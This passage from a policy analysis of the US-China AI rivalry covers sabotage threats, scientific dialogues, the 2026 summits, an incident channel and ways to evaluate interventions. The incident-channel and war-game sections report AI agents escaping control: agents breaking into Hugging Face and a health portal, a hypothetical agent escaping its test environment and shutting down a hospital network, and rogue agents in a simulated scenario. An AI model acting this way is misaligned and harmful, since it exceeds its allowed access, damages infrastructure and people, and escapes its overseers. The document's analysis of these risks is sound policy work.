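Frelinger and Mueller say that Rideout is not a plan to win the race or to restrict the pace of AI. It might therefore make war less likely but leave both countries racing, with no more time for safety research than before. MAIM is at least an attempt to slow the most dangerous work. If the threat works, that is a serious advantage for someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI.

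### Slower projects or more secret ones

A credible threat of sabotage would probably slow AI projects a little. Companies would have to spend more on security and might avoid concentrating all their best chips in one place. Governments might hesitate before announcing a programme to build superintelligence. The threat could slow projects in both countries, which is an advantage over chip controls that apply only to China.

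The threat of sabotage would also encourage secrecy, especially about the projects that outsiders most need to see. Publishing results carries little risk for a laboratory with an ordinary model, but it could invite an attack on one close to recursion. Arnold thinks a state with such a laboratory might even spread false information to make itself look further behind. Huge data centres are hard to hide, so secrecy would mainly affect what happens inside them. Each government would then know where its rival's chips were but less about what they were doing, which would make it harder to judge whether to attack.

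There is little direct evidence on whether threats to sabotage an AI project make a rival more open, because no state is known to have sabotaged another's frontier project. Chinese owners stopped submitting new supercomputers to the Top500 after American sanctions, which did much less damage than an attack would. Iran closed its bombed sites to inspectors, and Iraq moved its nuclear work into secret buildings after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. These cases differ from AI in many ways, and Iraq and Iran were attacked, not just threatened, but none of the three is evidence that threats make a country more open.

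Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could eventually make states more open to inspection. Governments rarely accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage might give them one. A state could prove that its data centres were not running a recursion and expect its rival to leave them alone. This would work only if the rival could verify the evidence and kept its promise not to attack. The United States and China have not agreed on how to inspect each other's data centres or on what counts as recursion. Until they agree on both, a laboratory that allowed inspections would mostly be helping a potential attacker, so public threats are more likely to drive AI projects into secrecy than to slow them much.

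## Dialogue and shared safety work between rivals

A government that fears a rival's AI can also try to persuade the rival to be more careful. Dialogue is an intervention because it aims to change the rival's rules, but the rival has to consent to it and can use the same meetings to influence the government in return.

Dialogue might work by introducing ideas that the rival's officials had not considered, or by helping people in the rival state who already favour restraint. It might also correct false beliefs about what each side is building, or give the two governments a way to talk before an accident leads to war. New ideas and support for people who favour restraint could have the largest effects, because they change what a government wants, but those effects are also the hardest to prove.

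### The Pugwash meetings

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences continued for the rest of the Cold War. Participants attended as individuals, but the Soviet scientists needed their government's approval to travel and reported to it afterwards. They could therefore pass arguments on to people in power, although they were not independent critics.

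One such argument, made by American scientists, was that systems for shooting down incoming missiles, though defensive, would speed up the arms race because the other side would build more missiles to get through. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made this case at a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, but most of the Soviet participants were unconvinced. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still arguing for missile defence to President Johnson. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such systems.

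The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists part of the credit in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He writes that senior Soviet physicists heard the American case repeatedly, at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, and took it to their own government. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds, since Moscow's missile defence system was expensive and worked poorly, and the United States had begun to build its own. Cost and American competition made Soviet officials want a treaty, and the scientists probably helped them see why one made sense.

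Pugwash had a more direct influence on nuclear testing. In September 1962 Soviet and American participants suggested using sealed automatic instruments, or "black boxes", to detect underground tests without sending in many foreign inspectors. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of them on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted more inspections, and the test ban treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal.

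Private scientists went further in 1986, when an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The two governments had argued for decades about whether such monitoring was possible. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, helped arrange the project.

Evangelista argues that this kind of influence was rare but powerful in the Soviet political system, because few people could reach the leader, but a leader who was convinced could change policy quickly. When Soviet politics opened up in the late 1980s, reformers were heard more easily, but their opponents could organise too, which made it harder for reformers to get their way. Chinese politics today is closer to the earlier Soviet pattern, so foreign scientists who want to influence AI policy there probably depend on a small number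 of Chinese colleagues with access to the leadership.

### The nuclear laboratory exchange of the 1990s

In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began working with the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. The scientists discussed how to verify arms control agreements and protect nuclear material from theft. In July 1998 they demonstrated a model system for guarding and tracking nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

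The exchange gave some Chinese weapons scientists a professional interest in arms control. It may also have made officials more confident that a nuclear test ban could be verified. China stopped testing in July 1996 and signed the test ban treaty that September, but it had just finished a series of tests and was under heavy international pressure, so the exchange was at most a minor cause.

It ended in 1999 amid accusations of espionage. A US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox alleged that China had stolen the designs of several American warheads, including the advanced W-88. Los Alamos dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, and prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret information, but never with passing secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him.

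The exchange can't have been the source of the W-88 leak, because China had the information by 1992, before the laboratories began to work together. The programme still ended, because any contact between American and Chinese weapons designers had become politically indefensible, whatever they discussed. The two governments held another joint demonstration of nuclear security technology in 2005, and a training centre they had planned together opened in Beijing in 2016.

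AI talks between the US and China have so far continued despite a scandal. Shortly before the November 2026 summit, the head of Nvidia resigned over his relationship with a woman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusations groundless. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents did not discuss the matter. But those talks involve officials exchanging general information, and researchers from rival AI laboratories working side by side would be much more exposed to suspicion.

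### Scientists' dialogues on AI

The closest successors to Pugwash are "Track 2" dialogues, in which researchers and former officials meet without representing their governments. One of the longest-running began in October 2019 between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing and the Brookings Institution. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) reports that this dialogue had held 14 rounds and published three reports on AI terminology by June 2026. Shared terms matter because officials can't agree to report a "loss of control" if the two countries define it differently.

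Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading Chinese and Western computer scientists. In March 2024 its participants met in Beijing and proposed several red lines. Under these, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or seek power. That September China published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day replicate itself, seek external power and try to take control from humans.

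The resemblance is close enough to make influence plausible, and some Chinese participants in the dialogues also advise their government. But the same ideas were appearing in newspapers, company reports and research papers, and Chinese ethical guidelines from 2021 had already said that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time. Evangelista used interviews and Soviet records to trace an argument from a conference to a policy. Nobody can yet do this for China, so it is unclear whether the dialogues introduced new ideas to Chinese officials or only made ideas they already had more respectable.

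### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have reached a series of small agreements since 2024.

| Meeting | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Held their first official talks on AI | Any joint commitments |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How to verify it |
| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | To start a new official dialogue on AI | Its agenda |
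| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | Regular talks and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and, according to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions | What either phrase means |

Both countries gave up little by making the nuclear statement of 2024, since neither was known to want a machine to decide when to launch a nuclear weapon. The statement was still new for China, which had not publicly made the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. Later negotiators can also build on it. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua contributors, suggests asking other nuclear powers to adopt it and extending it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and would instead examine each step from deployment to launch and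 agree where the risks lie.

The September agreement came out of trade negotiations. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during economic consultations that month, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. The two governments then announced almost identical terms, which ChinaTechNews compares in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference was that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing used "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

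Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also lead the AI dialogue. This gives the dialogue access to both presidents but makes AI safety easier to trade against tariffs and chips. Bessent's department also helped write the chip rule that Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen summit.

So far, the November round has produced statements by the leaders but no published rules. After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump told NBC that both men thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but when asked what that meant, he said, "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control the technology.

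Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which would go well beyond the nuclear statement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese account has Xi calling for AI to remain under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. Bessent's version also leaves it unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

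The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the formal dialogue between officials was due on 27 November. Almost everything needed to make the incident channel usable was left for officials to settle there.

### What an incident channel has to do

The case for a channel between the US and China strengthened in the summer of 2026, when nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would have happened if agents had entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure instead. It is unclear how either government would have convinced the other that such a breach was not a deliberate attack.

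Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory escapes its test environment and shuts down a hospital network in Shanghai. The laboratory first has to notice and tell the US government. Officials then have to decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and reach someone in Beijing with the authority to act. Finally, the Chinese government has to believe that it was an accident. A government that had attacked the hospital network on purpose would also call it an accident, so the message would need evidence, such as the agent's logs, that the company might not want a foreign government to see.

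Experts disagree about which incidents the channel should cover. VOA reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would include an agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country, while Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's threshold would catch problems earlier but could produce many alerts about minor intrusions. He also says both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The channel could therefore lead each country to regulate its own AI companies more closely, even without further agreement between the two sides.

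EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Past crises suggest that staffing matters a great deal. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A telephone line is of little use if officials think that answering it is a concession. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular contact before an emergency.

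A working communication channel between the two governments would reduce the chance that an accident leads to war. It would not slow either country's AI development, and might make both governments more comfortable moving quickly.

### What each side says it wants

The Tsinghua researchers describe dialogue as a way to manage dangers that cross borders, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. She proposes that they communicate about major incidents, discuss testing and take confidence-building measures on military AI. Sun hopes the two countries can come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors, and wants them to develop common ways of classifying and assessing risks.

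Xiao also criticises American export controls and says cooperation requires "a shift in mindset" in Washington. Chinese institutions thus present safety as a shared problem and American restrictions as an obstacle to solving it. They may well be sincere, but this framing would also help China get more chips.

US officials describe a narrower aim. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. After the summit, he added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

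*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This insight could make planners less likely to race against an imagined threat. But if Chinese officials read that Americans value the talks for revealing China's vulnerabilities, they have good reason to say less in them.

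The two governments agree most on incidents and testing. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations allow. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation.

### Whether agreements would bind only one side

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants AI agreements in order to break them. They say American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Because China is behind, they add, it would also gain from any rule that slowed everyone else. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and a poor Soviet record on arms control.

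They also think verification is close to impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack without any change that an inspector could see. They want Washington to keep its advantage by denying chips, tools and expertise to China and its allies, and by developing AI as quickly as possible.

Their point about verification is strong for limits on how a country uses its models, but weaker for limits on very large training runs, since the data centres are hard to hide even if the work done in them is not. Their own plan relies on controlling chips, so they can't consistently treat chips as impossible to track, though they do admit that enforcement is leaky.

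Dodge and Hochberg's history is also selective. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from each country watched. The Soviets destroyed more than twice as many as the Americans. The treaty removed a whole class of weapons for years before Russia violated it, and each side could check the other's compliance. Dodge and Hochberg claim that treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, which is hard to reconcile with American inspectors living outside a Soviet missile factory.

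The objection has little force against the agreements of 2026, because they limit nothing. A country that breaks a promise to exchange views gains no lead. For the same reason, those agreements can't slow a race. As an agreement requires more of its members, both the possible benefit and the risk of being cheated grow. A serious limit on training would need much better verification than exists today.

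### When safety knowledge makes a rival stronger

Even without a treaty, exchanging safety research could help a rival build better AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began partly as safety research, and companies now use it to make their products more useful. A reliable way to control AI agents would also let an army trust them with more tasks.

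Dodge and Hochberg make a similar argument from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology, including reactors, and trained their engineers. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. The comparison fits best where an exchange transfers general skills or equipment. Two governments comparing their rules for testing models would transfer far less than Atoms for Peace did.

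A better comparison for safety work is the electronic lock that the United States developed to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In December 1962 an American defence official described the idea in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt it. A lock makes a warhead safer without making it more powerful. Knowing that such locks existed was useful even without the designs, which might have shown a rival how to defeat them.

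Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They ask whether each kind of research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. On this basis, American and Chinese officials could compare the procedures they use to decide whether a model is safe to release. They would need to be more careful with tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, because a detailed test can show a rival which tasks to train a model for.

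### The case for a joint laboratory

In one of the more ambitious proposals, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries build the best AI laboratory in the world together. They think disarmament won't work for AI because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals. Unlike a missile, an AI model also costs almost nothing to copy. If both countries always had the same best model, neither could use it to dominate the other.

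A simple promise to share models would fail, because either country could hand over an inferior version and keep the better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading company from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek. The merged company would get the best researchers, the most computing power and both governments' AI investments. It would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, since having the same model means little if one side can run 10,000 times as many copies. Without a rival to beat, the company could take more time over safety.

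The proposal directly addresses the motive to race by removing the reward for coming first. That is an advantage over chip controls and sabotage, which mostly try to weaken the rival. The proposal also places people from each country inside the other's most important project, so a Chinese planner would have much less reason to fear what American researchers were doing.

A joint laboratory may not solve the problem of secret work. Each country would have all of the laboratory's knowledge, so a hidden national project could start from the joint model and would need only one improvement to pull ahead. Goldstein and Salib answer that the joint laboratory would have the most talent and chips, but it would have to keep that advantage over every private company in both countries, including American companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

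Sharing computing power would be at least as hard. Epoch AI estimates the United States' share at 75% and China's at 15%, so an equal division would give each 45%. Unless China built new data centres, the United States would have to hand over 30 percentage points, or 40% of its capacity. Washington is instead restricting the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent. Chan told AFP that even an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and a joint laboratory would require much more from both governments.

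Smaller joint projects would avoid most of these problems. Scientists from both countries could develop ways to confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, or test tools for tracing an escaped agent to its source. Such tools would be useful even if one side acted in bad faith, because each government could check them for itself. Like the black boxes of 1962, they would also give negotiators a technical answer to an objection that might otherwise end the discussion. The laboratory exchange of the 1990s suggests that the scientists should work at neutral institutes, use published methods, and stay apart from the researchers who build the most advanced models, so that another spy scandal would do less damage.

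## How to evaluate an intervention before and after it is made

Nobody can observe arms-race risk directly. If two countries do not race after one restricts the other's access to chips, the restriction may have prevented a race, or they might not have raced anyway. An evaluator has to check each step by which the intervention was supposed to work, and compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Both tasks are much easier if officials write down what they expect before they act.

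### What to decide before acting

A government considering an intervention should:

1. Set out each step from the act to a change in arms-race risk.
2. Estimate what would happen without the act (the counterfactual).
3. Choose measures for the capability gap, the rival's motive to invest, what each side can see, and domestic support for restraint.
4. Fix the dates on which it will judge the results.
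5. Decide what result would lead it to end the intervention.

The American limit on the AI chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for example, would reduce the risk of a race only if four things happened. Chinese companies would have to fail to find enough other chips, their models would have to fall further behind as a result, Beijing would have to respond without starting a crash programme, and American companies or officials would have to use the extra time to make AI safer. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, there would be only a 41% chance of all four happening.

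The causal chain should include what the rival believes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make preventive war less likely, distinguishes an adversary's fear that America will gain a decisive strategic advantage from its fear that America would use that advantage to trample it. Easing the second fear might be enough to prevent a war even if the first remained. An embargo could strengthen both fears, and an official who considered only its effect on computing power would miss this.

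It also helps to say which harm the intervention should reduce. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate several possible futures separately for war and for loss of control over AI. They give a future in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI development a high risk of war and a medium risk of losing control. They give a future with light regulation, similar to today's, a medium risk of war and a high risk of losing control. A single score for "risk" would hide this difference, although the ratings are judgements by researchers at an institute that favours a global halt to frontier AI. Warning a rival about superintelligence could involve the same trade-off. Rendall and colleagues think leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may be less likely to start a preventive war over it, but more likely to underestimate the danger of rogue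 AI.

To estimate what would have happened without the intervention, an evaluator can start with the rival's earlier plans. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists targets from China's Made in China 2025 programme, which Beijing announced in 2015. China was to make its own immersion lithography machines, which print fine chip patterns, before 2025, and the more advanced extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. If a Chinese company sells its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2029, that would not by itself show that the American controls of 2022 sped China up, because Beijing had chosen its deadline years before them. China may also miss its targets, so the evaluator should check how often it met earlier ones.

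The measures below are examples for a programme aimed at Chinese AI.

| Channel | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Months between the first American and the first Chinese model to reach a set score | It leaves out secret models |
| Motive to invest | Chinese state spending on AI and chips, compared with its earlier trend | Beijing may already have planned the increase |
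| Visibility | Share of leading Chinese laboratories that publish technical reports | Companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons |
| Support for restraint | New safety rules and the penalties regulators impose under them | A government may enforce rules only against companies it dislikes |

An evaluator should collect the same figures for the United States, since an arms race needs two participants.

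Each measure needs a precise threshold and a date. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since ended, asked forecasters whether a Chinese organisation would produce immersion lithography machines able to process at least 140 silicon wafers an hour before 1 January 2026. For extreme ultraviolet machines, it set a threshold of 90 wafers an hour and a deadline of 1 January 2030. Without the speed thresholds, someone could count a single laboratory prototype as a success. Using two dates also helps because the effects of chip controls may change over time.

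Under one possible rule, the chip-rental limit would lapse after two years if the capability gap is less than three months wider than forecast without the limit and Chinese state spending on chips has risen well above its earlier trend. Officials should set these figures before they have a record to defend. If they publish the rule, Beijing could announce a huge new chip fund just to get the limit lifted, but keeping it secret would let officials quietly ignore it. They could instead share it in confidence with a congressional committee or an outside auditor.

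### What models and forecasts can show

A formal model can show whether a causal chain makes sense and which assumptions it depends on. Root, for example, found conditions for cooperation only after adding shared dangers to a game that otherwise led to sabotage. Another RAND model assumes that states decide whether to speed up by weighing the perceived benefits of reaching AGI first against the perceived risks of racing. Two officials who disagree about an embargo could each enter their own estimates in such a model to find which difference explains their disagreement, though they couldn't learn from it what Chinese leaders believe.

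Forecasters can put numbers on those beliefs and on later events. To estimate the effect of a chip rule, an official could ask them for the chance of a Chinese crash programme if Washington adopts the rule, and again if it does not. If they answer 50% and 30%, the rule may account for only part of the 20-point difference, because Washington might be more likely to adopt it after learning something alarming about China that makes a crash programme more likely even without the rule. To avoid this problem, the official should ask forecasters to assume that everything known about China on the day of the decision is the same in both cases.

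Only one of the two forecasts can ever be checked against what happens. Forecasters can still earn trust by answering related questions that have clear results. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and one who gives it 20% scores 0.64. It takes many questions to separate skill from luck.

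Forecasting questions can take a long time to resolve. In December 2020, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked what share of the five largest chip-equipment makers' 2021 revenue would come from China. 63 forecasters replied, and the organisers settled the question almost 18 months later. They grouped it with questions about Chinese chip imports and American exports, which was sensible because any one trade figure can change for reasons unrelated to policy.

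Experts may forecast more accurately if they discuss their reasons. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares a crowd of forecasters with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them after considering one another's arguments. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the study, the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. But the study came out in May 2026, when only the first of its two deadlines, 2026 and 2030, had arrived. It is therefore weak evidence that either method can predict how China will respond to controls over a decade.

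### War games and simulations

A war game asks people to handle a crisis as if they were the decision-makers. It can reveal options and misunderstandings that its designers had not considered. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a large recent series, RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. They usually act as senior American officials advising the president, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The designers write a crisis in two turns and, after each turn, ask the group what the president should do.

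*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, in which American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company claims it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Participants often wanted more investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

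Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also wanted a way to check the technical claims behind both the Chinese plan and the company's request. These results suggest that if an American intervention provoked a Chinese crash programme, some American officials would respond with a programme of their own. An evaluation that considered only Beijing's response would miss this American reaction.

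Four groups played a different scenario, Robot Insurgency, which begins with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Smith and colleagues found that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This suggests that a useful measure of an incident channel between Washington and Beijing is how long the two governments take to agree on who caused an attack.

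Girven, writing about the series for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, and described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's centre for the geopolitics of AGI has since reported hundreds of simulations in *"Day After" AGI Games*. Even a series of that size may include only a few runs of any one scenario. If none of six groups chose to escalate, for example, the chance that a group would do so could still be 39%, because at that rate six groups in a row would choose not to escalate about 5% of the time.

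A larger problem is that the participants in these exercises play Americans, while China's moves are scripted. The exercises can therefore show how Americans might respond to a Chinese crash programme, but not whether an embargo would cause one. RAND's Abby Doll lists a 2026 report, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, on a game called Breakwater, whose subject is more relevant. According to its subtitle, the report offers only an overview and "initial observations". That caution is appropriate, because a new game can suggest how a rivalry might become unstable, but it must be played many times before anyone can say how likely that is.

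Wargame designers can learn more about cause and effect by changing one thing between games. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran nuclear crisis simulations for its *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the designers varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. An evaluator could test an embargo the same way, by randomly assigning teams to a crisis with the embargo or the same crisis without it. The difference in how the teams played would show how the embargo affected them. If most of the players were American, it would be weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond.

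AI systems could play the rival thousands of times. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in November 2025 in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI adversary in an imagined Arctic crisis. The organisers ran the game to test whether an ordinary commercial model, given some extra instructions and information about national priorities, could behave like a state.

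War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that AI players invent facts, are overconfident, and change their decisions when someone rewords the instructions. It also points out that human players have quirks, but designers can average out some of these by repeating a game with different people. Repeating a game with one AI model is less helpful, because a bias from its training could affect every run. For example, an AI player that acts like a Chinese official in a thousand games may be repeating what American analysts have written about Chinese officials.

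### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose officials estimate that, without intervention, there is a 40% chance of a race in which both countries cut corners on safety. They are considering a denial measure that could lead to one of three responses. All numbers here are invented.

| Response to the measure | Chance of response | Risk of a safety-cutting race | Chance × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
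| Crash programme | 50% | 55% | 27.5% |
| Slower rival | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Talks | 15% | 15% | 2.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 40.25% |

The expected risk is 40.25%, slightly above the 40% baseline, so the measure does not reduce the risk, even though a good response is as likely as a bad one. The crash programme raises the risk by 15 percentage points, which outweighs the benefits of the other two responses.

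How unlikely would a crash programme have to be for the measure to help? Keep the other two responses in the same proportion, so that a slower rival accounts for 70% of the remaining cases and talks for 30%. The average risk in those cases is then (0.7 × 30) + (0.3 × 15), or 25.5%. If *c* is the chance of a crash programme, the measure helps only if

55*c* + 25.5(1 − *c*) < 40

which means that *c* must be below about 49%. Officials therefore don't need to know *c* exactly, only whether it is above or below that figure. If experts' estimates range from 35% to 65%, the expected risk ranges from about 36% to 45%, and the honest conclusion is that nobody knows whether the measure would help.

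The baseline matters even more. If the risk without the measure were 30% and the other figures stayed the same, the measure would help only if the chance of a crash programme were below about 15%. If the risk without it were 50%, that threshold would be about 83%.

A rule for ending the measure could make it worth trying. Suppose withdrawing it at the first sign of a crash programme would cut the risk in that case from 55% to 45%. The expected risk would then fall from 40.25% to 35.25%. But Beijing might continue its programme after Washington withdrew the measure, just as it continued to restrict Nvidia's chips after Washington allowed some sales again. If withdrawal made no difference, the expected risk would stay at 40.25%.

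### Comparing groups after the act

Once a measure is in force, an evaluator can sometimes compare how affected and unaffected companies or products change over time, as the studies of the 2007 product controls and the Entity List did. This method, known as difference-in-differences, suits denial measures that cover only part of an industry. Evaluators can't prove that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the measure, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before it. They should also allow for stockpiling, which can hide the early effects.

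The method has a serious weakness for questions about arms races. Suppose Washington blacklists half the companies in an industry, and Beijing responds by subsidising the whole industry. Research then grows by 30% at the blacklisted companies and 25% at the others. The comparison attributes only 5 percentage points to the blacklisting, even if neither group would have grown without it. It misses the national response, which is what turns an embargo into a race, because that response affects both groups. Measuring the response this way would require a comparable country that faced no restrictions.

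Ganguli compared scientists just above and just below the threshold for a Soros grant. This method, called regression discontinuity, suits any programme with a fixed rule for who qualifies. It measures the effect only on people near the threshold, so the result may not hold for the most accomplished researchers. It also fails if people can choose which side of the threshold they fall on. The scientists could not, because qualifying depended on papers they had already published before 1992. But Nvidia could design chips to stay just below an American limit, so buyers of those chips are not a fair comparison for buyers of chips just above it.

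A lottery is better still when a programme has more suitable applicants than places. An exchange for Chinese and Western safety researchers could draw names from its qualified applicants, then follow both the winners and the losers. Comparing the two groups would show whether the exchange changed the researchers' work or contacts, but not whether the researchers influenced the Chinese government.

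Other interventions happen once and affect a whole country, so there is no comparison group. An evaluator has to use archives and interviews to reconstruct how decisions changed. In a good archival study, the evaluator starts with rival explanations and works out what documents each would have left behind. If an air strike caused a weapons programme, the papers should show little serious work before the strike and, soon after it, new orders and funding decisions that refer to the attack. A detailed weapons plan from the year before would count strongly against that explanation.

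Governments often open their archives decades later, if at all, and the records can be biased because officials sometimes write what their leaders want to read. In the meantime, an evaluator can use budgets, satellite images and interviews with people who have left the country, but should treat the conclusions as provisional.

| Intervention | Most suitable method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
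| Imposed reform | Archival study, with comparisons between occupation zones if their rules differ | War and occupation change many things at once |
| Funding | Lottery or comparison around an eligibility rule | Individual careers say little about government policy |
| Denial | Comparison of affected and unaffected products or companies | A national response reaches both groups |
| Sabotage or attack | Archival study and physical inspection | The target hides what it rebuilds |
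| Dialogue | Archival study and interviews | The same ideas may have arrived by other routes |

An evaluator will often need more than one method. For example, comparing companies could show that an embargo slowed Chinese research, while interviews or documents could show whether it also persuaded the leadership to start a national programme.

### Why a slower rival may not mean a safer world

Slowing a race can raise the total risk of a crisis by making the race last longer, even if each year becomes safer. In the Perry World House collection, Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI would increase the risk of miscalculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the dangerous period would last four years, with a 5% chance of a serious crisis each year. The chance of at least one crisis is then about 19%. If denial stretches the period to seven years and reduces the yearly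 chance to 4%, that total rises to about 25%.

This argument depends on what people do with the extra years. Better safety research or an agreement on inspections could reduce the yearly chance. In this example, it would have to fall below about 2.9% for the slower race to be safer overall. An evaluator who finds that China has slowed down should also check whether both countries are spending more on safety and whether the two governments understand each other's projects better. If neither has changed, the delay may only have postponed the danger.

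### Common errors

Agencies often count what they did instead of what changed as a result. The Allies carried out more than 33,000 inspections in Germany after the First World War without learning how many weapons remained hidden. Counting blacklisted laboratories or meetings with Chinese officials has the same weakness, since an agency can usually raise either number without affecting the rival's behaviour.

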